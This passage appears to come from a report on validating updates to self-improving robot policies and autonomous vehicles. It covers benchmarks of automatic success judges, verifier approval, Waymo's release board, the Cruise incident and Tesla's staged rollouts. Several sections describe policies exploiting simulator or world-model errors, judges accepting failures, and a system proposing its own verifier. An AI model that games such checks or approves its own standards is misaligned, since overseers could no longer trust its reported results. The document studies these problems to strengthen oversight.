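The same could happen with the bottle-packing arms. Suppose the simulator makes the necks of wet bottles too easy to grip. Early policies rarely grasp the neck, so their simulated and real scores agree well. Further training then favours neck grasps because they always hold in simulation. The simulated score rises while the real arms start to drop bottles. More simulated trials would only measure the misleading score more precisely, and engineers could not predict the drops from the earlier correlation.

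World models have a similar weakness, because a policy can learn movements that the model wrongly shows as successful. *WoVR* (2026) tested an existing method that trains policies inside a world model. Real success rose by 13.4 points on one robot arm but by only 3.4 on another with noisier movements, and the researchers suggest that false predictions limited the gain. The 0.97 correlation in *WoVR+* does not rule out this weakness, because the researchers measured it before training policies by trial and error in the world model.

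Making the model more pessimistic does not by itself make it good at telling success from failure. In one experiment in *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), the researchers labelled all disturbed movements as failures, including 580 that had succeeded. The resulting model was less optimistic, but much worse at telling success from failure than the model produced by the researchers' own repair. They did not test whether the repaired model could rank policies.

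Some safeguards limit how far a policy can exploit these errors. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes keeping the imagined sequences short and the policy close to its original behaviour. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) updates the world model with new trials after each round, because an improved policy makes different mistakes from its predecessor. But an updated world model can give the same policy a different score, so engineers would have to retest the current policy in the updated model before comparing it with a candidate.

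Testing a policy in a second simulator that was not used for training can reveal that it has adapted to the first. This test will miss errors that both simulators share, such as the same wrong value for the friction of wet glass, so the current candidate still needs real trials. These must be new, because a correction calculated for an earlier policy may not fit one that has learned to grasp bottles by the neck.

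## Can the system's own checks be trusted after it has changed?

A trial on a real robot is useful evidence only if the result is recorded correctly. In many self-improving systems, another model judges from images of the attempt whether the robot succeeded. These models make mistakes, and an update to either the robot or the judging model can make earlier test results out of date.

### How often automatic judges are wrong

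*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models as judges of 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms. These models take images and text as input and answer in text. The recordings came from 14 public collections, 12 from real robots and two from simulation. About three-quarters of the failures were not staged.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes that a judge accepts and the share of failures that it rejects. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77%. Judges did well when they only had to see which object had moved, but none scored above 60% on assembly tasks, where success depends on whether small parts have made contact.

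The average doesn't show whether a judge tends to accept failures or reject successes. On 30 scripted kitchen failures, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted 18, or 13 when the researchers used settings that reduced randomness. On another set of 30 failures and 30 successes, RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to detect robot failures, rejected all the failures but also 28 of the successes. Its developers had reported an accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of their test cases were failures, so a judge that rejected everything would have been almost as accurate.

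When the images were unclear, the judges tended to answer "success". In one recording, an apple fell on the way to a bowl, and a judge wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. That judge wrote more before its wrong answers than before its right ones, so too little reasoning doesn't explain such errors. Cropping the images to the important area raised Gemini's average by 2.3 points. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

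Even a judge that makes the same kinds of mistakes with both policies makes an improvement harder to detect. Suppose a judge accepts a share *a* of successes and a share *b* of failures, and a policy's true success rate is *p*. Then

measured success rate = a × p + b × (1 − p)

measured gain = (a − b) × true gain

The factor a − b equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. A judge with 77% balanced accuracy therefore measures a true gain of 20 points as about 11, and detecting that smaller gain takes roughly three and a half times as many trials. The judge can also score the worse policy higher if the two policies fail in different ways. For example, it might detect every bottle that the incumbent drops but miss the caps that the candidate leaves loose.

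Newer judges do better on familiar robots. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a judge on 52,598 recorded attempts. It reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new recordings of the SO-101, a low-cost arm that also appeared in its training data. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra reached 93.3% with fewer images. But RoboJev's score fell to 78.2% on 459 attempts from combinations of laboratory and robot not covered in its robot training. The model it started from scored slightly higher, at 79.4%. RoboJev's confidence also became less reliable, as the average gap between its predicted chance of success and the actual success rate grew from about 3 percentage points to 15.

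Final camera images can't show the results of some robot tasks, such as playing a tune. For *RUIBench* (2026), a benchmark for the interfaces through which AI agents control robots, GPT-6 Astra judged attempts from these images. On 23 tasks, it rejected 4.6% of one agent's real completions and 1.3% of another's. The researchers had left out six tasks whose results the images couldn't show, because the judge rejected many real completions of them.

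Written rules and people can also fail to show whether a robot succeeded. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites an analysis of failed robot attempts in which about a quarter involved a success rule that contradicted the instruction or added a condition the instruction didn't mention. Of the 200 videos that people labelled for Chen, 65 had no clear outcome.

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed about 150 verifiers and sorted them into people, written rules, learned models, and signals that a policy or world model already computes about itself. They reviewed published work and ran no tests, so they give no overall rates of wrongly accepted or rejected outcomes. Their main finding is that verdicts that take less time and fewer resources to obtain generally provide less information about whether the robot did its task.

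They also found that benchmarks report a policy's success rate much more often than the error rate of the check that judges success. They want developers to report the check's two kinds of error separately, because a wrongly accepted failure can enter the training data as a good example, while a wrongly rejected success wastes usable data.

### When the same model acts and judges

Zhou and colleagues warn that if one model both proposes actions and assesses their safety, the same prediction error can affect both decisions. Suppose glare on a wet bottle makes the model estimate that the bottle's neck is 2 cm to the left of its true position. The model sends the gripper there and misses. When it then checks the grasp, it may make the same error and report a successful grasp.

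If this happened in ten of every hundred grasps, a separate judge that misses a fifth of these failures would accept two of them, while a judge that repeats all of the policy's errors would accept all ten.

The verifiers that need the least compute are especially vulnerable to this problem because they use signals from the policy, such as its certainty about its next action. Wan and colleagues point out that these signals measure whether a movement looks reliable or familiar to the policy, not whether the task succeeded. A failure that looks familiar can therefore get a high score.

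A separate model helps only if it makes different mistakes. In *FailBench*, when at least one of two judges got an attempt wrong, both got it wrong in only 28% of cases, on average. Yet a majority vote of the three best judges scored 78%, against 76% for the best judge alone. On the assembly tasks, the vote scored only 55%. A vote can't add information that the images lack. Force and sound can reveal contact that a camera misses, and four of the collections included such recordings, but Navasardyan and colleagues gave the judges only images and instructions. ENPIRE's scoring program for pin insertion does use force.

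Training can also give separate models the same errors. RoboJev learned partly from labels that GPT-6 Astra helped to produce, so agreement between the two judges is weaker evidence than agreement between judges trained independently.

### Retesting the judge after training

A judge can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. For example, engineers may have tested it on an early policy that often dropped bottles, while the retrained policy holds bottles securely but leaves caps loose. The judge's error rate from that test is weak evidence of how well it detects loose caps.

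Wan and colleagues suggest two ways to find out. People can label trials from the first and last versions of the policy in the same way, then compare the judge's error rates on each. Developers can also score both versions with a panel of judges that played no part in training:

share of the gain confirmed = gain measured by the panel / gain measured by the training judge

Suppose the success rate rises from 60% to 80% by the training judge's scores, but from 58% to 63% by the panel's. The panel's scores confirm only a quarter of the gain. Robotics researchers had not yet made these measurements for a learned verifier when Wan and colleagues wrote their survey.

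### Approving a new verifier

A self-improving system may also propose a new verifier, perhaps with a different success check or a lower threshold. Zhou and colleagues argue that the new verifier cannot approve itself, because it would be applying the standard in question. The old verifier isn't a reliable judge either, because if the new one corrects its mistakes, the two will disagree exactly where the old one is wrong. A verifier that accepts more updates isn't necessarily better, since some of those updates may be harmful.

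Zhou and colleagues instead compare the robots that result from using each verifier. Such a test could have four steps:

1. Make two copies of the system, with the same policy, past experience and budget for further learning.
2. Let one copy choose its updates with the old verifier and the other with the new verifier.
3. Score both resulting systems on the independent evaluator's protected tasks, with the same scoring rule.
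4. Replace the old verifier only if the new one led to a better system and met safety criteria that people fixed before the test.

Suppose the old verifier for the bottle-packing arms keeps four of 20 updates, and the resulting system packs 84% of the bottles in the protected test. The new verifier keeps nine updates, but its system packs only 79%. If that difference is real, the old verifier should stay in use.

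The obvious objection is that these tests take too long. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a difference between 84% and 79% with 80% power takes about 940 trials of each system. At 90 seconds per trial, the trials alone would take 47 hours on one arm, and the two periods of learning and resetting the bottles would add more. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that repeating every test after every update could exceed the budget for physical trials and cause harm.

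Zhou and colleagues propose selective reassessment, in which engineers work out which assumptions an update has undermined, reuse the evidence that still applies, and run new trials on the safety questions that remain open. They present this as a research direction, not a finished method. It relies on someone correctly identifying what the update affects. It also saves less testing when the verifier changes, because the effects of that change appear only in the systems the verifier later selects.

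Developers can reduce how often they need the full comparison. They can first test both verifiers on recorded trials that people have labelled, which may rule out a poor verifier without moving a robot. They can also keep the verifier fixed while the rest of the system learns, as ENPIRE does with its scoring programs.

### Signed results and expiring scores

Even if every trial is judged correctly, the approval gate can still receive the wrong success rate. In AgenticRobotics, Yu tested a way to protect the results between the trials and the decision. An ordinary program, not a language model, reads the outcome of every trial and recalculates the success rate. It then adds a cryptographic signature that ties the rate to the exact checkpoint and evaluation command.

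If a summary gives a success rate of 63% but the individual records contain 53 successes in 100 trials, recalculating the rate from the records exposes the mismatch. If a result is attached to the wrong checkpoint, the signature no longer matches. Yu tested this method on 27 real result files and found that it detected all six kinds of alteration tested, while the system's existing way of reading results detected none.

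The signature protects the recorded outcomes, but it doesn't make them correct. If a judge counted a loose cap as a success, the program would include that error in the signed rate.

Retraining a policy makes its score out of date, even if the score was accurate. AgenticRobotics enforces retesting through a registry that stores each score with the version tested. The system cannot use a retrained policy in unattended work until its controlling agent has measured the new version. A success rate reported by a helper agent doesn't count. Yu reviewed common registries and standards for AI tools and found none with such a rule.

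By the November 2026 revision of the paper, the registry had passed its software tests, but the expiry rule had never taken effect in a real run. The rule also covers only changes to the measured artifact. New camera software or a different gripper could affect a policy just as much without changing its weights, and the old score would still look current unless the registry tracked those parts too.

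### What to recheck after a change

Zhou and colleagues list checks for changes to different parts of a robot. The encoder is a neural network that turns camera images into features, which are numbers that other parts of the system use. The controller interface passes the policy's commands to the controller. The monitor watches for signs of failure, and the backup controller takes over when the robot must recover or stop. The table adapts their checks to these five parts:

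| What changes | Why old evidence may not apply | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The robot gets into different situations | Safety violations in old and new conditions, including during retraining; whether the monitor still detects failures |
| Camera encoder | The same scene produces different features | Sensing errors, estimates of object positions, and the monitor's alarm threshold |
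| Controller interface | The same command may produce a different movement | Command compatibility, motor limits, timing, and handovers between skills or controllers |
| Monitor | It may miss different hazards or react later | Missed hazards, false alarms, response delay, and whether recovery is still possible after an alarm |
| Backup controller | It may not recover from the same situations | Safe handover, recovery time, and the situations from which it can recover |

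The checks are Zhou and colleagues' own synthesis of earlier research, and they don't prove that an arbitrary update is safe.

Suppose engineers give the bottle-packing arms a new encoder that works better on wet glass, and change nothing else. In a short test, the arms grasp more bottles and the monitor raises fewer alarms, which both look like improvements.

But the monitor also uses the encoder's features. It gives each grasp a slip score from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm above 0.7, a threshold that engineers chose with the old encoder. When they replay recordings of 100 earlier slips, only 60 score above 0.7 with the new encoder, down from 90 with the old one. The alarms are rarer partly because the monitor now misses more slips.

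The engineers can lower the threshold until the monitor catches 90 of the recorded slips again, then count how many successful grasps would set off a false alarm. However, the recordings come from arms using the old encoder, and the arms may move differently with the new one. Wan and colleagues point out that, in general, an alarm threshold's promised error rate holds only if later trials resemble the ones used to set the threshold. The engineers therefore also need new grasps from one supervised arm.

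Engineers should also use those grasps to check the delay between a slip and the alarm. If the new encoder takes 50 milliseconds longer to process each image, the backup controller may no longer have time to tighten the grip. Earlier results that don't depend on the images, such as those for the gripper's force limit and the stop button's response, can still be used.

The engineers also need to know whether the judge that scored the grasps uses the new encoder. If it does, the higher success rate is in doubt until people check a sample of the recordings.

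## How does a driverless-car company approve a new software release?

When Waymo finishes a new version of the software that drives its robotaxis, an internal group called the Safety Board decides whether the fleet may use it. The board considers evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, but no score is enough for automatic approval. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), who all work at Waymo, describe the procedure in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*.

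Waymo holds a review before any major change. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, major changes include safety-relevant software updates, expansion into new areas and a move to a new vehicle. The candidate under review is a specific combination of hardware, software, vehicle and service (such as taxi rides), so the same software in a different car would be a new candidate.

The reviewers ask whether a candidate's remaining risk is unreasonable. Both industry standards and regulations define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, not of all risk.

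### The twelve criteria

Waymo judges each candidate by twelve criteria:

| Group | Criterion | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|
| Driving performance | Collision avoidance testing | How well the candidate avoids crashes that other road users start |
| | Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, compared with human drivers |
| | High-severity assessment | Behaviour in situations likely to cause serious injury |
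| | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| | Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules in tests and on the road |
| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving, and stranded cars that staff must collect |
| Known weaknesses | Cybersecurity | Whether staff have assessed and reduced the risk of attacks |
| | Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have dealt with reported bugs, assuming the worst plausible harm from each |
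| Completed safety work | System safety | Whether staff have finished the hazard analyses and met the resulting requirements |
| | Verification and validation | Whether the candidate passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| | Risk management | Whether managers have reviewed the remaining risks and staff are resolving them on time |
| | Field safety | Whether staff are finding and handling new risks in the working fleet |

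The performance criteria measure how the candidate drives. Favarò and colleagues describe the four in the last group as process criteria, which measure whether staff have completed the required work and how thoroughly. A candidate could drive well in every test and still not be ready if nobody had finished analysing what happens when a sensor fails. Cybersecurity and the bug review are closer to the process criteria, since both depend on whether staff have dealt with known problems.

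For collision avoidance, engineers test the candidate in conflicts that another road user starts, such as a driver pulling out of a side street, and compare it with a reference driver. One reference driver that Waymo uses is NIEON (short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a computer model of a sober driver who is watching the danger. This is a tougher comparison than the average driver, who is sometimes impaired or distracted. A scenario counts in the candidate's favour if it avoids a crash that the model would have had, and against it if it crashes where the model would not have. Waymo also compares how likely each crash is to injure someone. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum score, so good results with cars can't make up for poor results with cyclists. Within a group, though, good results can still offset one bad scenario.

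The predicted collision rate also covers ordinary driving. Waymo estimates how many collisions the candidate would have per million miles at each level of severity, then compares the estimates with human rates adjusted to make the comparison fair. Serious crashes are too rare for test driving alone to show whether the candidate has fewer of them than human drivers. If human drivers had one serious crash every 5 million miles, a candidate would have to drive about 15 million miles without one before engineers could be 95% confident that it did better. Waymo therefore adds data on collisions and near misses from earlier releases, and simulates how those events could have turned out. The result then depends partly on how realistic the simulator is and how closely the new software resembles the old. Reviewers also consider how confident they can be in the estimate and whether the candidate does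 worse than earlier releases.

Software with a good average rate could still handle a rare situation disastrously, so Waymo assesses dangerous situations separately. It checks how the candidate performs in them, how many of the foreseeable ones its tests cover, and how often new kinds still turn up. If new kinds keep turning up every month, the tests are probably missing others. This assessment can include conflicts that the candidate starts, which the collision avoidance tests leave out.

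In its field safety programme, Waymo monitors cars already in service for new risks, and staff can suspend all or part of the service if they find a serious one. Waymo also regularly evaluates whether the programme is working well. Good monitoring makes staff more likely to notice a mistaken approval, but only after cars have been driving with the new software.

### Weighing the results

Favarò and colleagues write that there is currently no way to add all these risks into a single number, so the reviewers consider the twelve results together. No criterion formally outranks another. Kim's gate for grasping policies also keeps its measures separate, but it fails any candidate that falls short on one of them. Waymo has no such rule, and one missed target seldom leads its reviewers to find the risk unreasonable. But Favarò and colleagues say that single events have blocked a whole deployment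 and restricted one already under way.

Some criteria may still matter more than others in practice. Waymo often introduces a new test for information only and may later make it part of the formal review. The board also receives evidence beyond the twelve criteria. One report compares each release with earlier ones on measures that engineers can calculate often, to confirm that a change made the intended improvement. Other reviews check whether the company is ready to operate the service and handle incidents, for example when a release will take the cars onto freeways for the first time.

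Three levels of staff take part in the decision. Each test method has an expert owner who maintains it, writes a report on how the candidate release performed and presents the report to the more senior groups. A steering committee of technical and management leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board makes the final decision and is accountable for it.

They also set the targets before each round of evaluation begins. The owners propose targets, the committee turns the proposals into guidance, and the board approves the guidance with or without changes. Setting the targets first matters because managers under pressure to launch might otherwise lower a target after seeing the candidate miss it. This is only a partial safeguard, since the board that approves the release also approves the targets. Product staff take part alongside the safety, engineering, operations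 and legal departments.

### Approval with conditions

The board decides whether and how Waymo may use a release. Suppose a candidate meets every target except that it stops too often in heavy rain. The board could reject it or approve it only for dry weather and light rain. Favarò and colleagues give denser fog as an example of a condition the board might include or leave out.

The board also approves a plan for introducing the software in stages, and sets a maximum number of miles for the fleet. The mileage limit works through simple arithmetic:

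expected serious crashes = serious crashes per mile × miles driven

At a rate of one serious crash per 5 million miles, the expected number of serious crashes would be two under a limit of 10 million miles and 0.2 under a limit of 1 million. A lower limit reduces the total expected harm but not the risk on any one trip.

Finally, the board divides the permitted miles among cities, because the same rules can carry different risks in different places. For example, the software may be approved for rain up to a certain intensity, but one city may get far more rain near that limit than another. The board can give the wetter city fewer miles until Waymo knows more about how the software performs there.

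### Aurora and Gatik

Aurora, which launched its driverless trucking service in April 2025, centres its approval process on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the trucks are acceptably safe for a stated use. Aurora (2022) counted almost 500 claims in its safety case for driverless trucks, compared with about 200 for trucks with a person behind the wheel. Each claim goes to a team that must produce evidence for it. A Safety Review Board of senior leaders can then let the operation go ahead, restrict it or postpone it.

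Aurora must complete the safety case before its trucks drive on public roads without a person on board, according to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025). This condition is firmer than any of Waymo's twelve criteria, but it leaves much room for judgment. If a truck fails the test for a safety requirement, staff can fix the problem or reduce the risk, or the board can accept the risk. The board bases its launch decision on "a holistic assessment of safety", and the release process also covers business and legal risks. The chief executive is ultimately accountable for safety. By October 2025, Aurora had completed safety cases for several product releases, according to the company article *Guiding the Industry* (Beuse, 2025).

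Waymo's safety case explains why Waymo believes that each of the twelve criteria is reasonable and that its tests can show whether a candidate meets it. The case has twelve main branches, one for each criterion. The release review then applies the criteria to a particular candidate.

Gatik, whose driverless trucks carry goods between business sites, committed in October 2024 to an independent evaluation before starting driverless deliveries at scale. Gatik's *Moving at the Speed of Safety* lists six areas for assessment: safe testing, safety culture, engineering quality, cybersecurity, vehicle safety, and compliance with UL 4600, a safety standard written for driverless systems.

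By April 2025, the testing company TÜV SÜD had completed reviews of two phases: Gatik's approach to its safety case, and its approach to functional safety, which deals with the dangers that equipment failures cause (Demaitre, 2025, *Gatik gets independent safety assessment from TUV SUD for autonomous logistics*). A favourable review of an approach is weaker evidence than an examination of the finished truck, but Gatik had committed to outside evaluation as a condition of launching at scale.

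### What TÜV SÜD audited at Waymo

In November 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD had audited two of its programmes (Waymo, 2025). For the safety-case programme, the auditors reviewed Waymo's policies for writing claims, identifying evidence and managing the whole process, and interviewed staff to check that the company followed those policies consistently. They concluded that the programme followed guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard that covers safety cases.

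The other audit covered remote assistance, in which a person gives a car extra information about an unusual situation. The auditors reviewed training and working practices, and spent several days at an operations site. They found that the programme followed AVSC guidance on remote assistance.

Waymo's announcement describes an audit of how the company builds and manages its safety case. It doesn't mention the auditors approving a particular release, judging whether the twelve targets were strict enough, or repeating any driving tests. A company could manage its safety case well and still set a target too low. Beuse says that Aurora and other AVSC members worked on the safety-case guidance, so developers helped write part of the standard the auditors applied.

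Aurora commissioned a similar audit in 2024. TÜV SÜD spent two months examining the company's safety management system, its procedures for reporting hazards, assessing risks and assigning responsibility. It also assessed the organisation rather than a specific software release.

### Secret targets and self-approval

Waymo publishes what it measures but not what results it considers good enough. The published version of its high-severity criterion gives the threshold for deciding which situations are common enough to prioritise only as "X%". When a member of a mailing list on system safety asked in October 2025 whether Waymo had a public safety case that outsiders had verified, the reply from Ladkin (2025) began "I don't know" in *Waymo cars coming to London*.

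Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators need to agree on minimum benchmarks, and should first agree on which measures to use. They also refer readers to other Waymo papers that explain how the company sets targets for some of its tests. The need to agree on measures first reasonably explains the lack of a common standard, but Waymo could publish its own targets without waiting for one.

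A second objection is that Waymo approves its own software. Regulators have a say in where the cars may operate, and Waymo told California's utilities commission that the state's motor vehicle department had approved a larger area in November 2025. But in the process that Favarò and colleagues describe, the company's own board decides whether a release is ready.

Waymo replies in part that it has independent reviewers inside the company. The safety experts who wrote its safety case did not develop or run the tests it describes. The people responsible for those tests check the descriptions for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This can catch honest mistakes and wishful thinking, but it is less convincing as protection against commercial pressure, because the reviewers work for the company that wants to launch.

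Waymo also points to comparisons between its predictions and the fleet's later safety record. This is stronger evidence than an internal score because crashes on public roads are harder to explain away. However, it arrives after the public has been exposed to the risk, and combining results from many releases can hide one bad release. If a new version doubled the rate of serious crashes from one to two per 5 million miles, there would still be a 41% chance of seeing no more than one in its first 5 million miles, which would look normal.

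### The decision not to ground Cruise's fleet

Companies must also decide when to withdraw software they have already released. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, faced that decision after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped for a moment, but its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the robotaxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

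The next day, safety and engineering staff asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify doing so, given the cars' overall record. The chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case", an extremely rare event. These details come from a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and published.

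Cruise's record was weaker evidence than its executives seem to have thought. The company described the crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than 5 million miles. One injury in 5 million miles is consistent with a true rate anywhere between one in 200 million miles and one in 900,000 miles. The average is also weak evidence about a specific fault, because any car with the same software might have tried to pull over after a similar crash, however well it drove otherwise.

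Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that Cruise should have grounded its fleet. He notes that staff called the idea of tracking the pedestrian through such a crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", and he warns developers not to let their sense of what is reasonable override methodical safety engineering. Waymo addresses the same problem by checking how often new dangerous situations turn up and treating them as evidence that its tests are incomplete.

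Koopman also thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. A later paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024), adds that after hitting a pedestrian, the car could have waited for remote staff to confirm it was safe to move. Both precautions would have limited what the software could do alone, even if it misjudged the crash.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, partly because the company had not clearly told regulators about the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It later accepted the review's findings and announced that it had created the post of Chief Safety Officer.

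The review's often-quoted phrase "no captain of the ship" refers to Cruise's disclosures to officials. Quinn Emanuel did not examine Cruise's safety processes, so the review doesn't explain how the company originally approved the software. It does show that allowing staff to raise a concern isn't enough. Aurora has a useful rule that any employee can report a problem that might justify grounding its test fleet, but Cruise's staff also raised the question of grounding, and two executives decided against it.

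### How experience on the road reaches the next release

After the crash, Cruise wrote a software update that would have kept the car still, and said it would install the update before driverless service resumed. Driverless-car companies also use more ordinary events to improve their software. At Aurora, people who supervise trucks on the road flag events the software could learn from, and the trucks flag some automatically. Engineers recreate these events in simulation, with variations, and use the simulations to improve the next version. If a supervisor took control, engineers can also simulate what the truck would have done without help.

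Once engineers have adjusted the software to handle a recorded event, that event is no longer a held-out test, so they also need to test the software on events they didn't use for development.

Favarò and colleagues also use driving data from earlier releases as evidence about a candidate release, if the older configurations are still "behaviorally relevant". Deciding which data qualify requires judgment when the software learns. If retraining changes how a car passes cyclists, the earlier release's miles among cyclists are weaker evidence about the candidate, but its record at traffic lights may still apply.

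The AgiBot robot fleets described earlier load new weights every 25 or 50 training steps, with no separate approval for each version. Waymo instead approves a specific configuration at a specific time. Thousands of cars may collect data every day, but any safety-relevant software change based on that data must wait for a reviewed release. Some information can be shared sooner. For example, when one Aurora truck finds a closed lane, the company can update its map and send the change to the other trucks.

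Waiting for approval keeps a bad update from reaching the fleet as soon as training ends, but it also delays good updates. If the current version has a dangerous fault, the company has to restrict or suspend the service until the fix is ready, or keep running cars it knows have the fault.

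## What do shadow mode and staged rollouts add?

Tests before release cover situations that engineers have imagined or recorded. Shadow mode and staged rollouts add evidence from ordinary operation, where new situations arise. Shadow mode gives the candidate no control, while a staged rollout gives it control of a few machines at first.

### How shadow mode works

On a car, shadow mode has four steps:

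1. The candidate receives live camera images and other sensor data while a person or the incumbent software drives.
2. It calculates how it would steer, brake and accelerate. The car records these commands but does not carry them out.
3. Software compares the commands with what the driver or incumbent did. A large difference triggers an upload of the data from that moment.
4. Engineers review the uploaded cases to decide which was right, and may use them for training or testing.

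According to the car-technology site 42HOW, "shadow mode" usually refers to this comparison. The site also cites Cui Dixiao, chief scientist at IMa Technology, who describes shadow mode as part of a larger loop in which Tesla collects and uses driving data.

Tesla announced a shadow mode for its Autopilot driver-assistance system in October 2016. According to Ubergizmo (2016), recordings from this mode would help Tesla tell whether Autopilot could have prevented or caused an accident. Tesla described the mode more fully in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which Automotive Testing Technology International quoted in 2018. Features in shadow mode "run in the background without actuating vehicle controls". Tesla was running them in hundreds of thousands of customers' cars and comparing them with the existing Autopilot and with human drivers. In the year the letter covers,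 Tesla tested no cars in autonomous mode on California's public roads. Tesla's letter describes shadow mode as a way to develop features, not as a test with a pass mark.

### What shadow mode cannot show

In shadow mode, the candidate's steering never affects what it sees next. Suppose a fault makes it steer slightly left, so that the car would move 2 cm off course every tenth of a second. A human driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so every image the candidate receives shows a well-centred car, and its steering differs from the driver's by too little to trigger an upload. If the candidate were driving and didn't correct the drift, the car could be a metre off centre after five seconds, with its wheels over the line. Shadow mode can't show whether the candidate would steer back, because the driver never lets the car drift.

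Shadow mode also can't record how other road users would have reacted to the candidate. If the candidate would have pulled into a gap that the driver didn't take, engineers can only simulate what the car behind would have done.

Agreement with a human driver is also weak evidence that the candidate is right. In January 2026, five human drivers in Austin, Texas, passed a school bus that had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out (National Transportation Safety Board, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). A shadow candidate that would also have passed the bus would have matched all five drivers, so the comparison would not have triggered an upload.

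RACE applies a similar idea to robot arms. It ranks policies by comparing their proposed actions with successful recordings, but it isn't shadow mode because it uses stored data instead of a live feed. On an arm, the comparison also stops being useful early in a task, because the incumbent's actions determine what the candidate sees. Once the incumbent has gripped a bottle by the body, the candidate sees a bottle held that way, even if it would have gripped the neck.

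### Tesla's release stages

A staged rollout lets the candidate act, so it can reveal drift, failed grasps and people's reactions. A typical rollout starts with employees, moves to volunteers and then reaches other users in waves. Before it begins, the developer should decide how long each stage lasts, what result would stop the rollout and which version to restore. For the bottle-packing arms, the rule might be to run the candidate on three arms for two weeks and restore the incumbent if they drop more than 3% of bottles. Any contact with a person would stop the rollout immediately.

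Tesla released version 14.3 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, in stages in 2026. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must keep watching the road. Employees got the version first, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, indicated that a wider release might follow within days, according to Quartz. Clubic's *FSD v14.3* reported that on 7 April Tesla began sending it to members of its early-access programme whose cars have the newer HW4 computer. Some owners received a revised version, 14.3.2, later that month.

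Tesla has said little about what lets a version move to the next stage. When it released a lighter version of FSD for cars with the older HW3 computer, its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that early-access customers would get it first and that more cars would follow "over the next few weeks" based on feedback, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Rises Premarket*. The rollout began on 29 June but stalled. It restarted in July with a new build that Elluswamy thought would probably go to everyone, as Teslarati reported in *Tesla's AI Chief just hinted at something big for FSD v14 lite* (2026). The stall is consistent with feedback holding a version back, but Elluswamy's mention of feedback doesn't give outsiders a threshold they can check.

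Fleet trackers provide some details of how a version spreads. Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (September 2026) relies partly on the tracker Not a Tesla App to report that version 14.3.10 began going out on 19 September. Another tracker, Tessie, publishes statistics on how widely each software version has spread. A tracker can count only the cars that send it data, so its percentages may not match the whole fleet. Its data also don't show why a version stops spreading. Tesla may have found a fault, or it may have a newer build ready.

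A new version can be worse than the last and still reach owners. In July, a Teslarati writer found version 14.3.6 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving more hesitant than its predecessor on local roads. The steering wheel jerked back and forth during turns, and the car cancelled the driver's turn signal three times. Some other owners had noticed similar problems, but others had not, according to *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14.3.6 review* (2026). A few people's impressions can't establish that the version was worse overall. The writer expected the steering to be fixed in the next release, not by going back to the old version.

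### The driver as part of the gate

At every stage of Tesla's rollout, a person can correct the software before a mistake becomes a crash. Since version 14.3.2, Tesla has also asked drivers who take over to label the reason as critical, comfort, preference or other. In *Tesla Summon got insanely good in FSD v14.3.2* (2026), a Teslarati writer chose "critical" when the car signalled for an illegal left turn, but thought other drivers might label such cases differently. If they do, a change in the number of takeovers labelled critical could partly reflect who was driving.

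Crowdsourced data for version 14 of Tesla's FSD showed roughly one critical takeover every 1,000 to 1,400 miles, according to The Standard's *Tesla shares surge as Musk promises wide FSD v15 rollout next month*. Someone who used FSD for 30 miles a day would have to take over about once every five to seven weeks. A driver's attention could slip in that time, but the rate is still far too high for a car with nobody at the wheel. A low crash rate with supervision therefore shows how well the software and driver work together, not whether the software could drive alone.

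One feature in version 14.3.9 gives the driver less chance to correct a mistaken swerve. When the car predicts a frontal collision that braking alone may not prevent, FSD can switch itself on and steer around the hazard. Light braking does not cancel the manoeuvre, so the driver has to steer firmly to regain control. Tesla's limits on the feature therefore matter more than usual. It works only on highways, at speeds below 85 mph and on dry enough roads, and it stays off if the car detects pedestrians or cyclists.

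### How many miles a stage needs

A stage can end without a serious crash because the candidate is safe or because it has not driven far enough. If serious crashes happen independently, at a constant average rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in *m* miles is

P(no serious crash) = e^(−λm)

Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week in 2025, according to US government figures in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The table uses that mileage to compare a version that has one serious crash per 5 million miles with a version that has two:

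| Stage | Miles | Chance of no serious crash at 1 per 5 million miles | Chance at 2 per 5 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the fleet for a week | 200,000 | 96% | 92% |
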